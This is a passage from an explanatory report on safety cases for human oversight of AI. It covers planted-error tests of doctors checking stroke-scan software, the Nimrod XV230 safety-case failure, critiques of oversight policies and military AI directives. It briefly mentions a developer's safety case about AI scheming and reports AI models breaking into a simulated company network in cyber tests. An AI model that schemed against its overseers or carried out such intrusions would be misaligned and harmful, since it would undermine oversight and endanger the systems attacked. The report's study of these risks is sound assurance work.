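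Most figures on a manager's screen are not SPIs. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. Even the share of objects a camera misses is not an SPI until somebody decides how many misses are acceptable, given what the car's other sensors pick up. By the same test, the number of scans the stroke software reads each month is not an SPI, but the share of planted errors that doctors catch becomes one when the hospital sets a minimum and links that minimum to its claim about detection.

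UL's *Intent and key principles* describes a standard for products that operate without human intervention, so using safety performance indicators (SPIs) for doctors extends them beyond their original purpose. The definition of an SPI applies easily to doctors, but doctors, unlike cameras, may look more carefully when they suspect they are being tested.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of such events before they happen. For the hospital, the number of patients harmed by a missed bleed is a lagging indicator and the detection rate for planted errors is a leading one. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the two, which would help the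 hospital check its test. If doctors keep catching 70% of planted errors while more and more patients turn out to have had missed bleeds, the planted errors are probably too easy.

A breached threshold is evidence against the claim, but the claim can be false even when no threshold is breached, because no set of indicators covers everything that could go wrong. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose further indicators to assess how well the first ones work, such as the number of losses that occurred while every lower-level indicator looked normal. Whenever a patient is harmed without any warning, the hospital should ask what it failed to measure as well as what the doctor missed.

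The hospital also has to decide what it will do when an indicator crosses its threshold. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues list responses from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet. The hospital could have a second doctor read every scan that the software has cleared, limit the software to daytime, or switch it off. It should choose in advance, because a manager who gets a bad result in a busy winter will be tempted to wait for the next one.

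### A rule for planted errors

Suppose the hospital plants ten errors a month, a little more than the six or seven bleeds the software really misses. Every three months it counts how many of the 30 planted errors its doctors caught, and reviews the safety case if they caught 15 or fewer.

| True detection rate | Chance that the rule triggers a review |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 50% | 57% |
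| 40% | 90% |

Under this rule, doctors who still catch 70% would face a needless review about once in 15 years. If their detection rate has fallen to 40%, the hospital will very probably find out, but this takes about three months. It can take longer if the decline begins shortly before a count, because good results from the earlier weeks hide it.

The software misses about 20 bleeds in three months. If doctors catch 40% of these instead of 70%, they miss six more. If later checks rescue half of those six patients, as in the earlier calculation, three more people are seriously harmed before the hospital learns that anything is wrong.

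The hospital could react faster by holding a review after any month in which doctors catch five or fewer of the ten planted errors. If the catch rate fell to 40%, this rule would trigger a review in 83% of months. But it would also raise a false alarm in 15% of months, nearly twice a year, and staff would soon stop taking the reviews seriously. Planting 30 errors a month would match the quarterly rule's accuracy in a third of the time, but the planted errors would outnumber the real ones by more than four to one and might make doctors unusually alert.

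Milder declines are harder to detect. Doctors who catch only 60% of planted errors no longer meet the hospital's claim, but the quarterly rule would trigger a review only 18% of the time. The hospital can add a yearly rule to review the case whenever doctors catch 75 or fewer of the year's 120 planted errors. This would detect a fall to 60% about three times in four, with a false alarm about one year in 20.

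The invented claim said that the hospital would withdraw it if a test put the figure below 70%. But if the hospital applied that condition to every batch of 30, doctors who catch exactly 70% would fall short about four times in ten by chance. The hospital should instead run a larger test when the quarterly result drops to 50%, and withdraw the claim if the larger test fails. The 2021 definition of SPIs deals with the same difficulty in cars. If a safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't refute it, so engineers have to look at the record of the whole fleet.

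### Updating the case from live data

Some researchers want software to update a safety case while the system runs. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach three numbers to a claim: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. In the simplest version, they come from counting successes and failures:

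belief = successes ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

disbelief = failures ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

Herd and Heinemann's example is a program that spots traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief was about 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. They then raised the uncertainty because the test images might not represent real roads well. In a driving simulator, a monitor checked each video frame to see whether the program had missed too many nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises gradually while the program stays within the threshold and drops at once when it crosses it. They chose this approach over standard probability theory, in which one failure after thousands of successes would barely lower confidence.

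A quick penalty makes sense for a car, but the method would be less useful for human control. A video camera produces thousands of results an hour, while the hospital's rule produces four a year. Even after a year of four successes and no failures, the formula gives a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.33. The position of every cone was also known in the simulator, whereas on a real ward nobody knows at the time that the software and the doctor have both missed a bleed, unless somebody planted the case as a test.

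Live updating works better for conditions the hospital can observe directly, such as the software's version, the workload and who is on duty. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes safety cases with marked placeholders for claims that need evidence from operation, so a program can find every part of the argument that a change affects. The stroke hospital's case assumes that a radiologist is on duty whenever the software runs. If the rota showed a night without one, the program could flag each claim that relies on that assumption. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), found similar schemes in which monitoring triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

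Assumptions about how people behave are harder to monitor. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a process for rechecking them throughout a system's life. An evaluator uses two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to assess how the design helps people anticipate events and stay in control in different scenarios. The evaluator also documents the context in which each assumption holds. The team repeats the process on a schedule to update the safety case, and uses it between these updates to detect signs that the case needs revision.

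One assumption about the stroke software might be that doctors can tell a scan it has cleared from one it hasn't read yet. An update that changes the colour of the labels could make that assumption false. The process that Post and colleagues propose could identify such an assumption, but the hospital would still have to plant errors to learn how many bleeds doctors miss when it is false.

### How soon a claim of inability expires

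Triggers cover only the changes that somebody foresaw, so a safety case also needs an expiry date. The right date depends on how fast the outside world is changing. Claims that an AI cannot do something become outdated especially quickly.

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer"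 (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

The institute's forecasts had already proved too slow. It measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a developer finds that its best model can manage one-hour tasks, and argues that a dangerous attack would take an expert four hours. That gap would close after two doublings, which is 16 months by the November estimate and just over nine by the February one.

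A claim about one fixed version of an AI lasts longer because the version doesn't improve by itself, although people can still give it better tools. But developers often want a claim to cover the next model too. DeepMind's safety case about scheming was meant to extend to immediate successors within four months. Its reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable criteria. They also noticed that the company was working to add some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because those abilities would make it more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

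Advances in AI elsewhere can weaken a hospital's safety case even if its own software never changes. The stroke hospital's case probably assumes that outsiders can't tamper with the scans or the labels. That assumption may have been reasonable when AI could not break into a well-defended network unaided. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to reassess their resilience, and the hospital should add such news to its list of triggers.

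### New safety case or partial retest?

Writing a new safety case for every software update is impractical, and few updates require one. The hospital needs a new case if an update changes its claim or the reasoning behind that claim. If only some of the evidence is out of date, the hospital can replace that evidence.

- The supplier changes how the software exports bills. The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same archived scans. If every label is the same and appears on the screen in the same way and at the same speed, the old evidence still applies.
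- The supplier retrains the model. The hospital needs a new miss rate for the software and a new detection rate for the doctors. It can keep the times from its drills for stopping a drug, because the nurses and the pumps are the same.
- The software starts to order drugs itself. Doctors no longer stand between the label and the treatment, so the old argument fails and the hospital has to start again.

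If a hospital retests only the software after the model is retrained, it can overlook a drop in the share of errors that doctors catch. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 80 bleeds a year, but only 50 of the new version's misses are of a kind the old version made. Doctors catch 70% of those 50, or 35, and 40% of the other 30, or 12. They now catch 47 of 80, or 59%, down from 70%, although the software's score is unchanged. The hospital also has to update the planted errors, or it will keep measuring how well doctors catch mistakes the software no longer makes. UL 4600 has a similar provision for cars, which says engineers should consider updating the indicators whenever they assess the effect of a software update.

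Lee and colleagues provide a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It requires a formal procedure for changes, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case. This is a good outline, but the comparison only has to show no statistically significant decline, and a small test will rarely find one. If doctors caught 21 of 30 planted errors before an update and 15 of 30 after it, the difference would not be significant by the usual tests. The hospital should instead require evidence that detection is still above the level it promised.

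Comparing each version only with the last one can also hide a gradual decline. If the hospital tolerates a loss of three percentage points at every update, five updates could lower its detection rate from 70% to 55% without any of them failing the comparison. The original threshold should stay in force until somebody openly argues for a different one.

Retesting takes time, and waiting can be dangerous if the old version has a serious fault that the update repairs. At ten planted errors a month, the hospital would need three months to collect 30 results on a new version. It could first run a simulation with errors that the new version has made on archived scans, which might take a week. It could then release the update with a second doctor reading every scan the software clears, and stop the second reading once the live results support the claim. To do any of this, the hospital needs a contract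 that lets it delay an update and return to the old version if the new one turns out worse.

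## Telling a working safety case from paperwork

A hospital can retest its software after every update and collect every signature, and still have a worthless safety case. A well-documented example is the safety case for Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. That safety case was complete by 2005, and the aircraft caught fire in mid-air in 2006.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of these aircraft, XV230, took on fuel from a tanker over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) reports in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of refuelling. Soon afterwards, a camera operator reported flames on the starboard side. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first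 warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The crew had followed their training, but they couldn't reach the part of the fuselage where the fire was, and it had no automatic system to put the fire out.

After a two-year investigation, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a hot-air pipe had ignited fuel, which had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system that used its hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. Together, these changes put fuel near a very hot surface. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Ministry of Defence's manual on safety cases for aircraft, states that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft broke that day.

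The ministry had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturers' successor, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the ministry's own Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this saw little point in looking for dangers, and preparing the safety case became form-filling.

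The manual lists what the authors got wrong about the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

| Claim in the safety case | What was true |
| --- | --- |
| A system there would detect and put out a fire | There was no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and parts of the pipe had none |
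| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

A mechanic or a pilot could have corrected most of these claims in a few minutes. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

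The false claim about fire suppression was especially harmful because it gave anyone worried about a fire there a reason to stop worrying. In a hospital, the claim that a doctor reviews every scan can reassure people in the same way, even if nobody has seen that review work.

### Why nobody noticed

BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and the review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much remained. But anyone who read BAE's reports carefully could have found this out.

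The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project. The team did not read the reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. When it dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Because three organisations were involved, several people seemed to have checked the safety case, but none of them had checked it properly.

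They also missed a later chance when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a summary by a former safety regulator, notes that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

Haddon-Cave condemned the military's "paper safety", but he also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He still calls safety cases "invaluable", and he wanted shorter ones, written in-house with the help of the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Critics often cite the Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system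 is safe but do little to make it so. The Nimrod is evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but one accident can't show how often that happens.

### Arguing backwards from "safe"

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks they go wrong because of the question their authors set out to answer. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her objections. Safety case authors are prone to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports their conclusion and ignoring evidence that doesn't. They also try to provide assurance after the system has been built.

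Suppose the stroke hospital asks a manager to show that its doctors catch the software's errors. She will probably collect training certificates and last year's clean incident record. If the hospital instead asks her how a missed bleed could harm a patient, she is more likely to think of the night shift, when one doctor reads every scan.

The Nimrod's safety case fits Leveson's description. Human Factors 101 reports that the review called the work "archaeological", because its writers dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

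Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but they reject the premise that safety cases only ever come at the end of development. They are right about the method, since engineers are supposed to start the safety case while they can still change the design. But hospitals usually buy finished software, so Leveson's second objection applies more to them than to aircraft manufacturers.

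One remedy is to change what a safety case claims. Haddon-Cave endorsed a proposal by two York safety researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they still need to act. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have achieved little by itself, because a complacent manager can assume that risks are controlled as easily as she can assume that an aircraft is safe.

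### Safety work that cannot reveal bad news

Drew Rae and Rob Alexander described a related problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). Some safety activities make people more confident without revealing much about how safe the system is. The people doing them may be honest and careful, but the activities would produce the same reassuring results even if the system were dangerous.

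A calculation with invented figures shows the difference between a good and a bad check. Suppose that in one hospital in five, doctors catch too few of the software's errors. An auditor who inspects training records passes 99% of the good hospitals and 95% of the bad ones. A hospital that passes still has about a 19% chance of being bad, down from 20% before the audit. If it instead passed a seeded-error test, which 90% of good hospitals and 10% of bad ones pass, the chance would be under 3%, though its managers might feel equally reassured by either result.

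Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, heard about such audits when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. The inspector added that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce major accidents, partly because these accidents are so rare that counting them shows little. Imagine 200 oil platforms, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident in any year. Together they would average two accidents a decade. If a new law on safety cases halved the risk, they would average one. But even if the law had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of one accident or none in the decade after it. Equipment and working practices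 would also change over those ten years, so it would be hard to know what had caused any improvement.

The remaining evidence is mostly opinion, such as HSE's survey of people who work under Britain's offshore regime. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that one could ask the same awkward questions about any safety activity. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to replace safety cases with another untested method, but it gives no reason to believe that safety cases work.

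There is better evidence about how safety cases go wrong. The Ministry of Defence's manual lists faults that the Health and Safety Executive has found in poor safety cases, including assertions in place of arguments, unstated and unjustified assumptions, and poor treatment of human factors and software. A safety case for doctors who oversee an AI is almost entirely about human factors and software, which authors have often handled badly. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further published criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and a dependence on the culture of regulation.

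Researchers could learn more by planting errors in safety cases, such as a reference to a fire suppression system that doesn't exist, and counting how many the reviewers find. This would show whether the people who approve safety cases can recognise a bad one, though not whether safety cases save lives.

### Recorded doubts and other methods

Defenders of safety cases have developed ways to counter confirmation bias. Authors can record defeaters, and reviewers can write counter-cases, as the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case did. SCSC's published guidance on avoiding bias covers cultural changes and ways to represent arguments for and against a claim.

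These methods help only if somebody has to act on the doubts. BAE recorded doubts by leaving hazards "open", but the ministry and QinetiQ signed off the work anyway. A hospital should therefore decide in advance that a serious defeater blocks approval until someone answers it with evidence. Who writes the defeaters also matters, because people defending their own safety case can easily list twenty weak objections and answer them all. Kelly warned that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions, and that this skill is often missing.

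Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people reason, and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to bring together evidence about risks throughout development. Both have a point. A company that has to produce a persuasive document has a reason to collect persuasive evidence. But someone still has to interpret the evidence and notice, for example, that a test on weekday mornings proves little about nights. The hospital could reduce the bias toward persuasive evidence by having one team run the tests and another write the argument.

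A fixed rule is sometimes better than an argument. A rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot pipe might have saved XV230 even if the safety case was written carelessly. A comparable rule for the stroke software would set a legal minimum for the share of errors that doctors must catch.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green raised a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They also legitimise flawed systems, because promising that a person will check the results lets officials defend an algorithm they could not defend by itself.

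The experiments with doctors only partly support Green's first claim. People miss many of an AI's errors but also catch many. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept most of their correct answers when the AI gave wrong advice.

The second claim is harder to test, but the invented hospital shows how oversight could legitimise a dangerous arrangement. The software there misses 80 bleeds a year, and a second reading the next morning rescues half of the patients whose bleeds the doctors also missed. Suppose the doctors catch only 20% of the software's misses, but managers believe the doctors catch nearly all of them and cancel the second reading to save money.

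| Arrangement | Bleeds the software misses | Doctors catch | Second reading rescues | Patients harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors and second reading | 80 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Second reading only | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Doctors only | 80 | 16 | 0 | 64 |

The doctors help in every arrangement that includes them. But the managers overestimate how much they help, and that does more harm than the doctors prevent. The hospital would have been better off keeping the second reading intact and having no doctors check the labels.

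Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, rather than simply removing the people. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. This is close to a safety case with a tested claim about human control. His argument therefore counts against a hospital that cites its doctors as a safeguard without measuring how well they catch errors, and supports one that plants errors to test them.

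### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 TechDispatch on oversight lists twelve assumptions that it describes as flawed. A hospital can turn each one into a check. The assumptions below come from the paper, but the checks are this report's suggestions for the stroke hospital.

| Flawed assumption | A possible check |
| --- | --- |
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for | Compare the hospital's patients and scanners with those in the supplier's tests |
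| The system will hand over unusual cases | Give it unusual scans and count how many it passes to a doctor |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Have doctors read matched scans with wrong labels and with none |
| If a person supervises, the decision isn't automated | Count the scans that nobody opened before treatment |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Have a junior doctor reject a label in a night drill, without calling a manager |
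| People and machines work better together | Compare the errors of doctors alone, the software alone and both |
| Overseers have suitable ways to override the system | Correct a label and see whether the correction reaches the ward |
| Explanations improve oversight | Plant errors with and without explanations |
| Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings | Measure how many of the software's real errors doctors catch |
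| Overseers know what to do | Run an unannounced drill |
| Overseers are able to do it | Plant errors on the busiest shift |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Find out whether targets reward speed more than care |

The hospital could do most of these checks without seeing inside the software, so a supplier's secrecy doesn't justify skipping them.

The paper defends oversight as well as criticising it. It focuses on real-time oversight because a person can then still intervene before a decision takes effect. It recommends giving overseers enough time, training and support, and checking their work through audits and samples. It defines "effective" oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which is a much harder standard to meet than having somebody present.

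### What financial regulators doubt

In May 2026 the journalist Philip Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to keep overall accountability than to have a person in the loop.

They were proposing to keep human oversight. In June the FSB asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that the FSB identifies six forms of oversight, including direct human approval of every decision. Financial institutions would choose between them based on factors such as how much is at stake and how autonomous and explainable the AI is.

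This makes sense for a bank that makes thousands of small decisions a day. No employee can check them all properly, but a manager can watch the overall pattern of losses and complaints, and the bank can often repay a customer it has wronged. It makes less sense as a substitute for a doctor checking a scan, because a patient with a missed bleed needs treatment before the monthly figures come out. Accountability doesn't enable anyone to spot an error, but it can give a senior manager a strong reason to find out whether her staff can.

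People sometimes find problems that nobody designed a test for, which is a good reason to keep them involved. Anthropic's staff found the fourth cybersecurity incident by hand after a search by AI agents had missed it. But a hospital can't measure a detection rate for errors that nobody has thought of, so the rate in its safety case should cover only the kinds of error it has tested.

### Safety cases that would fit any AI

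Critics of AI safety cases also charge that they describe roles and procedures without measuring what the AI or its overseers can do. Consider an invented passage from a hospital's safety case:

> Trained radiologists review all outputs. The Clinical Safety Officer monitors the system's performance. Staff report any concerns through the incident procedure.

All three sentences could be true, and they would still be true if the hospital switched to software that missed three times as many bleeds, or if its radiologists never caught another error.

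This charge is only partly true of the developers of the most advanced models. DeepMind's safety case rested on tests of what Gemini could do, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the field's testing methods are rigorous. But DeepMind assumed, without demonstrating, that human oversight would work. A safety case can therefore rest on good measurements of the AI's abilities while its claims about people have hardly any support.

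Feakins and colleagues think the problem goes deeper. They compare recent work on safety cases for advanced AI with the older practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and find that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method:

- In the older practice, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model.
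- Safety engineers begin by identifying what could cause harm. AI researchers tend to concentrate on catastrophes, and it is unclear how they should treat the same fault when it causes less damage.
- In one published example, the authors support the claim that an AI poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence, and give no argument to connect the two.
- Some researchers imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, since a more powerful system needs a more careful organisation.

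An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. If an AI developer's main argument is that it looked for dangerous behaviour in the finished model and found none, a safety engineer would want to know what the developer did earlier to make such behaviour unlikely.

The comparison with aviation is limited because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, whereas engineers understand why a wing holds. Good decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence of a safe result. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that many of the older quantitative methods will struggle with advanced AI. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than one in aviation does.

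The older order of work is still useful because it puts removing a danger before managing it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers can't remove every relevant fact from the training data. But they can train the model to refuse, add other safeguards because that training is imperfect, and then have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

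The stroke hospital could apply the same steps before it bought anything. It could first ask for software that only flags suspected bleeds and never labels a scan "no bleeding". That would prevent false "no bleeding" labels, although doctors might come to treat the lack of a flag as an all-clear. The hospital would have to test whether they did, add a second reading if necessary, and have a named manager accept the remaining risk. If it wrote its safety case after the software was running, it would probably never consider the first step of asking for flag-only software.

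The newer practice may have misled other critics. Bowen and colleagues object that once a developer has a single compelling safety case, "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers keep evaluating a system until they retire it. The older practice requires this, but the Nimrod's owners left their safety case unread even though their industry had decades of such practice. Even a complete history of good design decisions would not show how many errors a hospital's doctors catch.

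### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can learn a lot about a safety case in an afternoon by asking four questions, none of which requires special knowledge of AI.

1. Could any result have made the case fail? Ask for the pass mark and proof that somebody set it before the test. Then ask what the hospital would have done if doctors had caught only 40% of the planted errors. If the answer is that it would have written a different explanation, the test was for show. The organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case signed it off with 40% of the hazards open, so it is hard to imagine a finding that would have stopped them. A record of past failures is a good sign, because it shows that the test can produce them.

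2. Did it change the design? The Ministry of Defence's manual points out that having a safety case does not reduce risk unless somebody acts on the findings. Ask what is different because of the work, such as a second doctor at night or a feature that the supplier removed. Kelly described the "apologetic safety case", whose authors explain that something "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because", when they should have fixed it. A hospital that can't alter the software can still change how it uses it. Occasionally the first design really was good enough, but the authors should then be able to name the alternatives they considered.

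3. Does swapping the model change a number in it? Cross out the name and version of the AI and write in another. If the document still reads correctly, it describes the hospital's procedures and not its software. At a minimum, the software's miss rate and the doctors' detection rate should need measuring again, and any claim about what the AI can't do should come with an expiry date. Then imagine replacing the doctors. If no figure depends on who they are, nobody has measured human control. A changed number is not enough by itself, however, because a supplier can update a benchmark score that has nothing to do with the hospital's patients.

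4. Who may stop deployment on its strength? Ask for a name, and find out whether that person can refuse without the consent of whoever bought the software. A hospital's own safety officer can do the job well if she has the authority and her career doesn't depend on the launch. Ask when she last refused or delayed something, and what happened next. If she has never done so, ask to see the most serious objection she has raised. QinetiQ's representatives could have refused to sign off the Nimrod's safety case, but they would have had to read it first.

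## Judging a case that can hardly be tested: military targeting and nuclear warning

A hospital that reads 20,000 head scans a year can plant errors among them and get a usable result within three months. Military decisions offer far fewer chances to learn. An air-defence crew may never fire at a real aircraft, and armies keep most records of their mistakes secret. A safety case for these decisions has to rely partly on exercises, history and judgement, and a reviewer needs to know which of these supports each claim.

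### What the British and American rules require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out JSP 936, a directive that governs British military AI. The directive requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording sensibly allows different arrangements for a bomb-disposal robot and for software that proposes targets, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. The ministry also declines to list which systems comply, because in its view compliance depends on how a system does its job. Each project therefore has to argue that its own system complies.

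Under JSP 936, confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it. "Risk owners", the people responsible for a particular danger, must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the AI's life. Where the evidence leaves real uncertainty, they must understand it and tell everyone involved in the operation. The directive provides no scale of dependability, so two risk owners could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. The Nimrod team was also judging its own risks when it rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

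The most useful provision for human control in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, covers AI that gives advice. It says projects should identify the operator's other sources of information and where they come from, to show how strongly the AI influences the decision. An officer who can compare a proposed target with a patrol's report is much better placed to judge it than one who has only the AI's summary. But JSP 936 distinguishes what projects "must" do from what they "should" do, and this provision is a "should". The cover note also calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished.

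The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. According to a summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, it requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Its central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

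The Pentagon's position, according to a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. But the directive permits weapons that pass its reviews to select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

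Software that only proposes targets may not count as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the programs that combine sensor data and select targets are themselves a weapon system, and that the definition should cover them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. Under a narrow definition, a drone could face stricter testing than the program that proposes its targets.

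President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One of the order's aims, quoted in a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would protect people if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no reliable public report of a new version has appeared. A safety case that cites the 2023 text should be reviewed if the directive is revised.

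The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June, would put more detail into law. It would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, and shut it down or take manual control. Liang reports that systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and that the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The targeting records would be valuable evidence because an investigator could compare the data the software had with what the officer saw. The Pentagon's operational test office would check whether systems work against "adaptive adversaries", although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

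The House bill was less demanding. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a section that would have the Pentagon review its own policies on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill passed by the full House with one that had only cleared the Senate committee. A later text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), refers to a joint explanatory statement, which suggests that negotiators had merged the two. The Senate committee's rules bind nobody unless they are in the final act, so a supplier that cites them should have to identify the section of the act that contains them.

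### The Patriot shootings of 2003

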